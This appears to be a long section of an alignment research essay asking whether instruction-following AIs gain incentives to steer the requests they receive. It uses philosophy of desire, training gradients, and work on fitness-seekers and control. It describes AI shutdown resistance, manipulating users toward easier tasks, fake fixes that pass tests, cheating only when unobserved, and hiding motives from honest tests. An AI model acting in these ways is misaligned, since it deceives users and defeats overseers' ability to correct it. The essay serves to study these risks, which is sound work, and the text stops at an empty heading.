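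### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

Philosophers have long been suspicious of creating desires in order to satisfy them, and an agent that drums up work so that it can complete it is doing something similar. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which will be neither pleasant nor painful, and you will never run out. If a life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains, the injection greatly improves yours, because a lifetime of satisfied cravings outweighs your milder wish not to be an addict. Parfit finds this implausible, and most readers will probably agree.

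His solution is to count only what he calls global preferences, which concern a person's whole life, or some part of it considered as a whole. Viewing your life this way, you would prefer not to be addicted, and he doesn't count the morning cravings separately. He rejects the simpler solution of ignoring any desire you would rather not have, because someone in great pain would rather not have the desire for it to stop, and that desire obviously counts.

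Both points apply to instructions. The programmer would rather not need to ask anyone to fix the shop, but the request is still a valid instruction. The programmer also has some idea of what the agent is for overall, and can judge a month of small, successful but unnecessary jobs against it, even after approving each one.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the drug case is possible. If you badly want the injection, know you are getting it and still want it, it is hard to see how you could fail to enjoy it. The injector then looks more like a friend who introduces you to a new food that you come to love and can always get, and calling this addiction makes it sound worse than it is. This is a good defense of harmless cravings in people, but a weaker defense of an AI that invents work. It relies on the injection being enjoyable, whereas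 a programmer usually cares about what a completed request achieves.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes Fehige's example of painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. If this does Kate no favor, perhaps preferences matter only when they are unsatisfied, which is the frustrations-only rule.

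Dietz objects that this view is radically pessimistic, because it implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born, and that a life with a single unsatisfied desire is worse. That is hard to accept about people, but it is part of the view's appeal as a specification for an AI, because an agent that gains nothing by existing has no reason to resist shutdown. The practical drawback is that such an AI would prefer that nobody asked it for anything, which is undesirable in an assistant.

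A puzzle about promises suggests how to keep some of the advantage without that drawback. Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, imagines a dean who has money for one temporary teaching post. If it goes to Classics, which needs it less than other departments do, her cousin will get the job. Smith gives funding Classics a moral value of 2 and funding another department a value of 8. If keeping a promise adds 10 and breaking one subtracts 10, the dean's options are:

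| | Keeping adds 10, breaking subtracts 10 | Keeping adds 0, breaking subtracts 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise the money to Classics and pay | 12 | 2 |
| Promise it and break the promise | −2 | −2 |
| Make no promise and fund Classics | 2 | 2 |
| Make no promise and fund another department | 8 | 8 |

The first set of values gives credit for keeping promises, so the dean ought to make a corrupt promise just to keep it. Smith calls this bootstrapping. She fixes it by removing the credit and retaining the penalty for breaking promises. The best option is then once again to make no promise and fund the department that needs the money.

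An AI that gets 10 points for every completed instruction can bootstrap in the same way, by prompting someone to ask for work that isn't worth doing. If it is instead only penalized for failures, it has no reason to do this. It still has a reason to do useful work, because the ordinary values of 2 and 8 still count toward its total, unlike those of an agent that only cares about avoiding failures. It also has some reason to discourage requests it expects to fail at. That could be welcome if it warns people honestly before they rely on it, but not if it exaggerates the risk.

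Smith's remedy has less effect once the promise has been made. If the dean has already promised the money to Classics, paying is worth 2 and breaking the promise is worth −2, so she should pay. An AI with the corresponding goal would have no reason to seek a pointless instruction, but it would usually carry one out if given one.

Dietz examines another way to avoid rewarding manufactured desires. Suppose a hypnotist can make someone want a copy of *The Song of Roland* and then buy them one. On this proposal, the hypnotist should not count the satisfied desire as a benefit when deciding whether to create it, because its existence depends on that decision. A bystander who knows that the hypnosis will happen anyway can still benefit the person by ordering the book. Dietz considers this a serious drawback in a theory of well-being, since how well someone's life is going would depend on who was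 assessing it and when.

This is less of a problem for an AI's goal, because a goal can refer to a particular agent and time without being a theory of anyone's welfare. When deciding what to say, the AI would ignore any instruction that would be given only because of what it said. Once the instruction arrived, the AI would take it as seriously as any other. But in a long conversation, almost every later request depends partly on the AI's next reply. An AI that ignored them all when choosing that reply would have no reason to avoid a careless suggestion that led to a request it couldn't fulfil.

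The comparison with desires is limited because Parfit, Fehige and their critics ask what is good for a person, not what a trained AI would pursue. The feeling that Kate gains nothing from her red tree is evidence only about the first question. Even if counting satisfied desires is a bad theory of well-being, training could still produce an AI that counts completed tasks. The drug case also differs because the person with the cravings is the one whose life is being scored, so any regret about the addiction lowers the score, whereas the programmer's regret about a month of pointless jobs needn't lower the AI's score.

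### Which incentives go with which goal

The table below assumes an agent that chooses actions for their effect on its goal, can influence the people who instruct it, and has some trouble with hard tasks. The goals about the next instruction and about overall scores don't specify what the instruction will be. The scores cover only the agent's own successes and failures.

Nearly every version of this goal gives the agent some reason to control its instructions. An agent whose goal is to carry out only its most recent instruction has a reason to prevent new ones, while an agent whose goal is to carry out as many instructions as possible has a reason to seek more.

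| What the AI wants | Steer toward easier tasks? | Secure more tasks? | Control which instructions arrive? | Obey a shutdown order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To complete the last instruction | No | No | Yes, to keep new ones out | Yes, but tries to keep it from arriving |
| To follow the next instruction, always looking ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes, to keep them coming | No |
| The most successes | Yes | Yes, any it might complete | Yes, to keep them coming | Not if it expects two or more further tasks |
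| The highest success rate | Yes | Only tasks easier than its average | Yes, to keep hard ones out | Yes |
| The most successes minus failures | Yes | Only tasks with better than even odds | Yes, to keep out those with worse odds | Not if it expects twelve or more further tasks |
| The fewest failures | Yes, if it can't avoid tasks altogether | No | Yes, to keep them out or get them withdrawn | Yes |
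| Herd's ranked list | No, if the current instruction is held fixed | No, if being open to instructions is enough | Some reason to make a shutdown order less likely | Yes |

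## The case that following instructions gives no reason to influence them

The agents compared so far all have a goal about their instructions, but skeptics deny that an AI needs such a goal to follow instructions well. An AI can be disposed to do whatever people ask without preferring that they ask for one thing over another.

People who keep their promises are usually like this. A colleague who promised to help you move house on Saturday will come even if it rains. But she doesn't spend the week promising people things she was going to do anyway to keep more promises, or try to persuade you that you only need help moving one lamp. If she did, you would suspect that she cared about her record and not about you.

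The comparison shows that someone can act reliably on requests without having a stake in them, but it doesn't show that training produces AIs like this. However, conscientious people avoid making promises they might break, and an AI that avoided hard instructions for the same reason would be influencing its instructions. So the argument depends on exactly what the promise-keeper wants.

### Conditional desires

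In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) compares having children with making promises. Frick defends the common view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a miserable person, but no moral reason to create someone just because they would be happy. On this account, we have reason to make people happy only if they exist, much as we have reason to keep a promise only if we have made it.

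*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a reply to Frick, points out that when such a condition is part of a goal, bringing the condition about can only make things worse. For example, wanting "if I promise, I deliver" to be true is logically equivalent to wanting to avoid "I promise and don't deliver", and making no promise avoids that just as well as keeping one. The reply argues that this is an appalling way to think about people, since it gives a happy life no value in itself. It is much less appalling for instructions, which few people value for their own sake. But an AI with this goal would want to avoid hard instructions, like the agent in the previous section that only tries to minimize its failures.

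The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley offer a better model in their 2008 article "Desires". As *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains, they think a desire has an object, which is what the person wants, and a condition under which it applies. Suppose you want ice cream later if you still feel like it, and then you stop feeling like it. Going without ice cream doesn't frustrate your desire, because your change of mood canceled it. McDaniel and Bradley compare this to a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails, so nobody wins or loses.

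In these terms, the object of the coding agent's desire is finding the fault in the online shop, and the condition is that the programmer has asked for this and still wants it. An agent that held the instruction fixed would have a reason to argue with a programmer who lost interest in the fault. The conditional desire avoids this problem because it ends when the programmer loses interest, which leaves the agent no reason to argue.

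A desire can easily seem conditional when it isn't. *Desires with Presuppositions* considers someone who seems to want tea on the condition that there is sugar. More plausibly, this person wants tea with sugar, and running out of sugar thwarts the desire instead of canceling it. The test is whether going without is in some way bad from the person's own point of view. Similarly, an AI might seem to want to fulfill any instructions it happens to receive, when it really wants to receive instructions and fulfill them. If so, having no instructions would be in some way bad from the AI's own point of view.

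In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2020) doubts that desires need a separate condition, and thinks the puzzles arise because "satisfied" can mean either that what you wanted came true or that the desire ended in the normal way. If you take a pill that removes your hunger, you end your desire to eat without satisfying it. On either account, talking the programmer out of a request does not fulfill it.

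Cancellation alone doesn't remove the incentive to steer, just as someone who expects to lose a conditional bet has a reason to hope that it will be off. Suppose an agent counts success as 1, failure as −1 and a canceled instruction as 0. If it has an even chance of finding the fault, the instruction to look for it is worth 0 on average. If it has a 95% chance of building the refund button, the instruction to build it is worth 0.9. The agent therefore gains by getting the programmer to cancel the first request and make the second.

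To be free of this incentive, the agent must not compare results across instructions at all. For every instruction i, it prefers success to failure:

(i, success) ≻ (i, failure)

If i and j are different instructions, the AI has no preference between any result under i and any result under j. This is the exact form of the skeptics' claim. Steering can't serve such preferences, because it only replaces one instruction with another.

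*Desires with Presuppositions* asks whether preferences like these amount to a desire. Someone stuck with a craving for chocolate may prefer eating some to eating none without really wanting chocolate. Bradley answers in the comments that a desire also needs something "warmer", like an urge. Designers don't need to add this warmth, since the preferences alone give an AI something to aim for once it has an instruction. A later comment suggests that having a conditional desire might also mean preferring to satisfy it rather than have it canceled. Designers should leave out that preference, because it would give an AI a reason to seek instructions it could fulfill.

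An agent with only these preferences has no reason either to influence its instructions or to avoid influencing them. When it can affect which instruction comes next, any added motive, even a slight preference for short jobs, can determine whether it does.

It also matters whether an order to stop cancels the earlier instruction or only outweighs it. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that an ordinary desire, such as wanting Bob to be happy, is conditional on its not having terrible consequences. *Desires with Presuppositions* objects that if a billion people had to die for Bob to be happy, you would still want him to be happy but would want to avoid the deaths even more. Bradley agreed that this was the better description. If an order to stop only outweighs an instruction to search for a fault, the agent still has some reason to search, and may look for a way to continue that doesn't count as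 disobedience. It may therefore be safer to tell an AI that an order to stop ends its task than to tell it that stopping takes priority over the task.

### A rule about actions

Motives that concern an AI's actions and not their outcomes, which Carlsmith favors and calls non-consequentialist, would have much the same effect. Someone with a non-consequentialist objection to lying asks "does this action involve lying?" and, if it does, refrains. They will refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five later, whereas someone who wanted to tell as few lies as possible would tell one now to avoid the five.

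An AI whose motive is to follow instructions evaluates each possible action by whether that action follows them. It obeys an order even if doing so will predictably stop it from following instructions later, for example because the order leads to its shutdown. Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI that tries to maximize how much it follows instructions over time.

The coding agent can foresee that proposing the refund button will probably bring it an easier request. That is a reason to make the proposal if the agent maximizes its chance of success at whatever instruction it gets. But if it has Carlsmith's motive, it considers only whether the proposal follows the instruction to find the fault. The ease of the next request doesn't affect that, so the argument for steering fails at this step.

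Yudkowsky has argued that powerful AIs will come to act as if they were maximizing a single, consistent measure of how good outcomes are. Agents that don't can make self-defeating choices, such as paying for a series of swaps that leaves them where they started. Carlsmith replies that an agent's preferences can be consistent at every moment and still change over time. For example, an agent could care on Monday about following instructions that day, and on Tuesday about following them that day. Time doesn't appear in the theorems behind Yudkowsky's argument, so it's unclear why they would rule this out. Carlsmith adds that the size of any loss from inconsistency matters too, and that people who want to succeed would often gain more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences perfectly consistent. This is a good reply to the claim that such an AI couldn't exist or would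 be useless, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

Carlsmith's main conclusion is that an AI of this kind can be safe even if its motives are somewhat flawed. If a superintelligent AI pursued a long-term outcome as hard as it could, a small mistake in its idea of a good outcome might ruin the future. An AI that follows instructions and rejects dangerous actions has to behave well only in the cases it actually meets, and it can make mistakes there as long as they aren't catastrophic. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier that may recognize cats reliably enough for everyday use even though specially designed pictures can fool it. Similarly, an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of following instructions might sometimes behave oddly without ever trying to seize power.

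This argument is more reassuring about seizing power than about steering. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith notes that sabotage or an attempt to take over the world would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. Suggesting a refund button violates no instructions, so an AI could follow its instructions faithfully and still make the suggestion for a bad reason. Such mistakes also do much less harm, and people can correct them once they notice a pattern. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than people to turn down power if their motives are strange.

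### Goals that start afresh in each session

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work, concluded in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that models in one test resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted, so the test gave little evidence of a drive to survive. An AI might still pursue each assigned goal ruthlessly even if it has no lasting goal. In the comments, researchers argued about whether such an AI would be just as dangerous as one with a lasting goal.

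A critic replied that the reasoning behind the resistance to shutdown was worrying whatever had prompted it, because an AI could rediscover in every session that staying on and gaining power are useful. Developers could forbid particular behaviors in the prompt, but the critic doubted they could list them all. For example, an instruction to allow shutdown wouldn't stop an AI from reporting its user to the government.

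In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a co-author who replied to the critic called this a crux. If developers can choose an AI's goal for each session, they can also add constraints that override it, such as a rule against doing anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. More capable AIs should understand such constraints better. To the co-author, a model that adopts the goal in its prompt seemed like "a powerful and dangerous tool", while one whose own goal persists across contexts seemed like "a dangerous agent in its own right".

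Some evidence already suggests that overriding constraints can be unreliable. A commenter asked whether a general statement such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user" would stop models from avoiding shutdown in the test. The reply was that it would not, because the situation is so odd that the model can't tell what the user intends. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules.

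The critic has a stronger case about shutdown than about steering. An AI whose goal for the session is to find the fault has a reason to stay on, to get access to more payment logs, and perhaps to keep the programmer from interrupting. It has no reason to propose the refund button instead, because that wouldn't find the fault. More reasoning won't lead it from this goal to a preference for easier tasks, since switching to one would mean abandoning the goal. That preference would have to come from something else, such as the completion drive.

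The completion drive also matters to the proposal. An AI with a goal about its instructions might have a reason to get an overriding constraint relaxed, while an AI that is merely disposed to follow instructions will follow that constraint like any other.

### Planning ahead within a long task

Developers want AIs that can work toward a result for months. An AI that does this must care about outcomes in some way, which seems to undermine the idea that it is only following a rule about actions.

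Carlsmith answers that the AI pursues the result because that is what following the instruction consists of. The AI doesn't want the result for its own sake or as a means to some later result. Carlsmith compares such an AI to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it. The AI loses its reason to pursue the result when the instruction ends.

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two researchers, considers whether planning would stay within such limits. One of them, Matt, imagines an AI that can complete a six-month research project but sees no reason to break into a server to get more computing power. It might know how to break in but never use that knowledge in its planning. A system could likewise choose chess moves by looking far ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

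The other researcher objects that researchers constantly notice they lack something and find a way to get it. Any novel six-month project would include more than ten steps that resemble the AI's training less than breaking into the server does. An AI that could manage those steps would probably try to get the extra computing power too.

Talking a supervisor into a narrower question is a normal part of research, so an AI could easily learn to steer its instructions this way, but it would also need a reason to do so. If it is planning to produce the result its supervisor asked for, getting the supervisor to ask for less doesn't help it produce that result. Skeptics can accept that planning skills carry over to many kinds of tasks and still deny that they lead an AI to seek easier ones.

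Planning makes a different kind of influence more likely. During those six months, the AI has some reason to keep its supervisor from changing or ending the project, and only its rule about following current instructions holds it back. Carlsmith discusses the danger that the AI will find something almost as bad that the rule doesn't forbid, a problem called the nearest unblocked neighbor. For example, it might obey every message telling it to stop, but delay a progress report until it had taken an expensive step that its supervisor would have questioned.

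The AI might also give the rule too little weight against the project. Making the rule absolute could backfire, because the AI may become obsessed with tiny risks of breaking it. Carlsmith therefore favors a rule with great but limited weight, which designers would have to set carefully.

The best reply is to make the project conditional, so that the AI pursues it only while its supervisor still wants it and considers it canceled if the supervisor changes their mind. It is unclear whether that condition would survive months of planning. Matt's opponent expects planning to overcome many trained habits. For example, an AI trained into a particular style of research might notice after six months that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and deliberately correct this. The opponent grants that the style would last better if it were part of the AI's goal. That suggests making the supervisor's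 continued consent part of the goal too, since a habit of checking in could wear away.

### Instructions that leave something to settle

Suppose the programmer writes only "sort out the billing problem". This could mean finding the fault, building the refund button or getting customers to stop complaining. Each follows the instruction in some sense, so the agent can make its task easier by choosing a convenient interpretation, without having to persuade anyone.

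The best reply is that there is usually a fact about what someone meant, which an AI can try to discover. A programmer who has spent all week answering angry customers may mean something different by the same instruction than one who has just read a bug report. The AI can also ask, or estimate what the programmer would have answered before hearing the AI's opinion. The AI's chance of success is mostly irrelevant to what the programmer meant, except that people seldom ask for things they believe to be impossible. An AI with a rule about actions would then do what the programmer most likely meant, however hard that was.

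Carlsmith warns against a similar approach that relies on the AI's uncertainty about what people intend. An AI that defers to people only because it is uncertain has an incentive to resolve the uncertainty in unwelcome ways, such as scanning their brains, and may stop deferring once it is sure. A rule of asking when in doubt and then following the answer doesn't create the same incentive.

The reply is weaker if the programmer hasn't decided what they want. The agent then has no preference to discover, so it has to help them decide. A rule can still govern how it helps, for example by requiring it to describe every option and honestly estimate how difficult each one is. But such a rule relies on honesty and on concern for the programmer, so the disposition to follow instructions is no longer enough.

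The position is weakest on how an AI interprets its instructions, because an AI could favor easy interpretations without having any goal about its instructions. It would only need a habit of doing so, which training over several turns of conversation might reward.

### Telling a disposition from a goal

Researchers can learn little from a single suggestion of a refund button, so they would have to look for a pattern. If the AI has a goal about its instructions, its attempts to influence them should depend on how much it stands to gain, as in the earlier example with numbers. Researchers could vary how much effort steering takes and how much the tasks differ in difficulty, while keeping the tasks equally useful to the user. If the AI is merely disposed to follow instructions, neither change should matter.

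The table compares an AI that has only the disposition with one that wants to complete as many instructions as possible.

| Situation | Disposition only | Goal of completing as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has given the AI any work | Waits | Looks for work |
| The AI can make its next request easier by doing its current task slightly worse | Does the current task properly | Accepts the loss if the gain is large enough |
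| An instruction will make the AI worse at later tasks | Carries it out | Has a reason to object or delay |
| The AI discovers an unfamiliar way to influence the next request | Ignores it | Uses it if it pays |

Giving an AI an unfamiliar way to influence its instructions would help to separate a goal from a habit. An AI might suggest simpler jobs because engineers often do so in the text it learned from. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Matt's opponent describes robust planning as planning that still works when it meets completely new obstacles. Researchers could apply this standard to influence by telling an AI that if its report is longer than 500 words, its next request will come from a list of easy tasks. A goal of getting easier instructions might lead the AI to write a longer report, which a habit of suggesting simpler jobs wouldn't do.

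Carlsmith points out that researchers can run such tests much faster and at a much larger scale on AIs than on people, and can change one detail at a time to see what matters. An AI hiding its motives could still defeat the tests by behaving well whenever it suspected it was being tested. A liking for certain kinds of work could also mislead researchers, so the easy list should contain work that the AI otherwise tends to avoid.

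## What training rewards and whether the resulting goal would last

Developers could use tests like these to learn what kind of AI they have already built. To predict what kind they will build, they would have to look at what training reinforces, which depends a good deal on where the prompts come from.

### Fixed prompts and live conversations

Suppose a developer draws each prompt x from a fixed collection D. The model, π_θ, writes a reply y, and a judge or a checking program returns a reward r. Training adjusts θ, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, to raise the average reward:

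J_fixed(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y from π_θ

It does this in small steps along the gradient:

∇J_fixed = E[r(x, y) × ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

Changing the model's parameters θ in the direction ∇ log π_θ(y | x) makes reply y to request x more likely. Training weights this change by reward, so well-rewarded replies become more common. Because the distribution of requests, D, doesn't depend on θ, this kind of training never reinforces a reply for bringing in an easier request.

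Now suppose the programmer can answer back. The agent gives a first reply y₁ to the message x₁, the programmer's next message x₂ depends on that reply, and the agent answers with y₂. If the two replies share one reward, the objective is:

J_conv(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂], with x₂ drawn from P(x₂ | x₁, y₁)

Its gradient has three terms:

∇J_conv = E[r₁ × ∇ log π_θ(y₁)] + E[r₂ × ∇ log π_θ(y₂)] + E[r₂ × ∇ log π_θ(y₁)]

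Here π_θ(y₁) and π_θ(y₂) are the probabilities of the first and second replies, each given everything before it. Two of the terms each reinforce one reply for its own reward. The extra term, E[r₂ × ∇ log π_θ(y₁)], reinforces the first reply for the reward that the second one earns. If some first replies lead people to ask for easier things, those replies tend to be followed by high rewards, so training makes them more common.

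In the earlier example with numbers, the agent's expected success was 0.59 if it left the request alone and 0.795 if it steered. Suppose steering lowers the first reply's own score from 0.80 to 0.75, because the reply spends time on the refund button. Training that rewards each reply separately then discourages steering. Training on the total favors it, since 0.75 + 0.795 is more than 0.80 + 0.59. Training on the total would discourage steering only if steering lowered the first reply's score by more than 0.205.

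Developers have good reason to want the extra term, because a clarifying question receives little reward by itself and its value appears only in the next reply. But since only the total reward counts, the term reinforces steering in the same way as the useful question. If r₂ still measures progress on the double charges, steering receives no reward. Developers can also change the training method to remove the incentive.

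Fixed prompts don't prevent every kind of influence, either. A human judge reads a reply before scoring it, so a model can score higher by changing how the judge sees the task. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human rankings to an objective that uses the person's views after the AI has influenced them. Within a single reply, a model can then gain by flattering the judge or hiding a flaw, so that the judge accepts a worse answer to the same prompt.

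### What current training looks like

Developers now use both arrangements. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) first trains a model to write one reply to a conversation from a dataset. It then lets the model continue its own conversations with a simulated user and rewards the model with the average score of its replies. This shared reward could favor replies that lead to easier requests.

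The model learned to exploit the reward model in both cases, partly in the same ways, such as asking many questions or offering the user a set of options. It offered options even when no user could respond, so the reward model's high scores for doing so are enough to explain the behavior. Seen only in the longer conversations, it might have looked like steering, because offering options shapes what people say next.

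*MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent on groups of complete conversations in which another model plays the user. Training makes the agent's replies more or less likely depending on how their conversation's reward compares with the rest of the group. The researchers exclude the user's words from the training objective, so the agent doesn't learn to write the user's lines, but it can still learn what to say to get a convenient response from the user.

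Agents can learn to exploit simulated users. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a highly predictable simulated user earned rewards that made it seem to be learning better, but tests with other models showed that its competence had declined. Training with a simulated user that behaved more randomly worked much better. Exploiting a predictable user differs from getting easier requests from one, though a shared reward can reinforce either.

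The length of training conversations limits what training can teach. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a kind of influence takes more steps than the training covers, the agent can't carry it out during training. Hour-long conversations could teach an agent to propose the refund button, but not to spend a month lowering a programmer's expectations. An agent with a goal that extends beyond the conversation could still work out a month-long plan itself.

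### Incentives that training leaves hidden

Few real collections of prompts stay fixed for long. A developer might retrain an assistant every month on the previous month's requests, which the assistant itself helped to shape. Researchers call this performative prediction: deploying a model changes the data it will meet. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, give the example of a bank that uses customers' open credit lines to judge their risk of default, which may lead customers to open more of them. They split the gradient of the model's loss into two parts:

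∇L = ∇₁L + ∇₂L

∇₁L treats the current data as fixed, while ∇₂L accounts for how changing the model shifts the data. Using ∇₁L alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose the loss is θz, where the data value z averages a₁θ + a₀ (with a₁ positive). If retraining in small steps on the latest data settles, it settles at θ = −a₀/a₁, twice the best value of −a₀/2a₁. Izzo and colleagues therefore estimate ∇₂L from how the data changed after earlier updates. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) extends their approach to problems that their assumptions exclude.

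This helps the bank, which wants a model that works on the customers it will actually have. But an assistant trained this way would learn to encourage whichever requests it handles well. A developer who treats each month's requests as given leaves out ∇₂L. The assistant may still change what people ask for, but no update reinforces it for doing so.

That protection can fail if some other part of the process rewards the change. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present when a behavior would improve performance, and hidden when the learner wouldn't pick up that behavior even with unlimited capacity and experience. They built small tests to find when a seemingly harmless change to training reveals a hidden incentive.

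In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. In another test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns it half a point more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers want the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to get more in the next round.

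Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but the agents often began to cooperate, and larger populations made this more likely. Copies that had invested in an easier future were doing better by the time of each selection.

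One common learning method failed the prisoner's dilemma test without such competition. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now usually cooperated on its previous move too, so it wrongly credits the present move with the previous move's benefits.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more than ordinary training did. In such cases, they write, the algorithm "changed the task rather than solving it as intended". The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems can't take advantage of the incentive. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that recommendations would change users.

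Developers of assistants do something similar when they train several versions and keep the one that users rate highest. A version that happens to lead people toward requests it can handle has an advantage, even if its own training used only fixed prompts. The effect may be small, because choosing among a handful of versions is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the winners. Later experiments found that language models trained directly on user feedback can learn to manipulate users, so the problem also occurs outside toy settings.

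### Which motives training selects

Knowing that training reinforces a behavior doesn't tell us which motive will produce it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside it that affect its actions. A pattern tends to gain strength if the actions it produces lead training to select it. A motive is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will bring about a particular result.

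Their main example is a causal graph for a coding agent. The agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how highly a reward model scores it, and these add up to its reward. The reward determines how much influence the patterns behind those actions will have once people start using the AI. That influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. To estimate how strongly training favors a motive, we can find its target on the graph and work out how much pursuing that target would increase the motive's influence.

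Three families of motives do about as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Schemers do well in training because influence would help them get something else they want, such as long-term power. Kludges combine narrower motives that together earn a high reward, perhaps one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model. A kludge could include a habit of suggesting simpler jobs without that habit serving any wider goal.

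If the reward always matched what developers intended, an AI that follows instructions would do as well in training as one that wants reward. But suppose one of the online shop's tests wrongly expects a customer to be charged twice. An agent that follows the programmer's intent will fix the fault and fail the test, while one that wants reward will keep the fault in just that case and pass. Every such error strengthens the unintended motive at the expense of the intended one, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect the errors to become harder to avoid as developers train AIs on more difficult tasks.

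The same method applies to the completion drive. With fixed prompts, an AI that wants to fulfill the instruction it was given gets the same reward as one that wants to fulfill whatever instruction it ends up with, because neither can change the instruction. So training on fixed prompts doesn't support the skeptics in expecting the first kind of AI, or Yudkowsky in expecting the second. In conversations with a shared reward, the second kind can get more reward by influencing which instruction it ends up with, unless the reward is measured against the original instruction.

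Factors other than selection also shape motives. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways to cheat that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler for a network to represent than many separate habits, but habits are quicker to use. Intended motives may also have an advantage, since developers describe them to the model and they are already familiar from its training on human writing. An instruction-following goal could therefore survive training that slightly favored another motive.

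Training might instead distort the intended motive. An AI that loses reward for refusing to satisfy a faulty test might conclude that developers wanted it to satisfy the test, rather than learn to want reward itself. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen describes an AI that still thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever earns reward. It would mostly act like a reward-seeker, though it might behave better if someone convinced it that it had misunderstood. Similarly, an AI that earned more reward whenever it narrowed a request could come to believe that people generally want narrower requests. It would then steer people toward them without thinking that it was putting its own success first.

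### One task and three motives

Mallen's fitness-seekers differ in how much of the future they care about. A reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, which needn't be a single conversation. If a developer rewards an AI separately for checking its own work, the checking is a separate episode. An episode could also span many conversations if the work in them shares one reward. A reward-seeker has a reason to influence the programmer's next request only if it thinks that request belongs to the current episode.

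An AI might care even more narrowly about what reinforces its current action. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, this is the return, a sum that usually gives less weight to later rewards:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the example with two replies, steering lowers the reward by 0.05 now and raises it by 0.205 on the next reply, so it increases the return whenever γ is more than about 0.24. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, a goal of maximizing return and a goal of maximizing the episode's reward lead to the same behavior.

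A deployment-seeker wants to be the AI that does the work, and will give up reward if necessary. Mallen considers this about as plausible as reward-seeking. For instance, an AI might start by doing well in training for the sake of some distant goal, then lose track of that goal because it never has to use it.

To compare these motives, suppose the coding agent has failed to find out why the shop charges customers twice. It notices that it could pass all the tests by ignoring repeated orders in the test data, but the shop would still charge real customers twice.

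An instruction-follower would keep looking or report its failure. It might mention the refund button as an alternative, but the prospect of an easier task would give it no reason to do so. A reward-seeker would use the fake fix if it expected the tests to determine its reward. It would also push for the refund button if success on the next request counted toward the same reward, but not if the episode ended before the programmer replied.

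A fake fix could get the deployment-seeker replaced if people found out, so it might do honest work for a customer who checks carefully and cheat for one who doesn't. It would promote the refund button if this kept the programmer satisfied enough to go on using the AI.

| Situation | Instruction-follower | Reward-seeker | Deployment-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake fix would pass the tests | Reports that the cause is still unknown | Uses it if that raises its reward | Uses it if nobody is likely to notice |
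| The programmer would accept a refund button | Mentions it if it may help the shop | Pushes it if the next reply shares the reward | Pushes it if that will keep it in use |
| Developers credibly offer a high reward for sabotaging the shop | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses, to keep its motive hidden |
| The programmer asks for notes to help a newer model take over | Writes good notes | Writes notes that will score well | Has a reason to leave something out |

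Offering an AI a reward for sabotage is an example of what Mallen calls an honest test. Developers really would give the reward, and the AI can tell that accepting might stop them from deploying it. A reward-seeker accepts because it doesn't care what happens afterward. In practice it might not believe the offer, especially if developers had used earlier tests to train this behavior away.

Honest tests can also leave developers with a harder problem. If they keep removing AIs that reveal their wish for reward, the remaining AIs may include some that pass because they want to be deployed. Mallen thinks competition could push companies to keep filtering this way, since an AI that looks aligned is more useful to them than one they know isn't. The resulting AI would care more about who gets future work than the reward-seeker it replaced did.

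Neither of these fitness-seekers values completed instructions for their own sake. The reward-seeker would drop the programmer's request if something else earned more reward, and the deployment-seeker would rather stay in use while failing at requests than be replaced by an AI that completed them.

### How these motives might change in use

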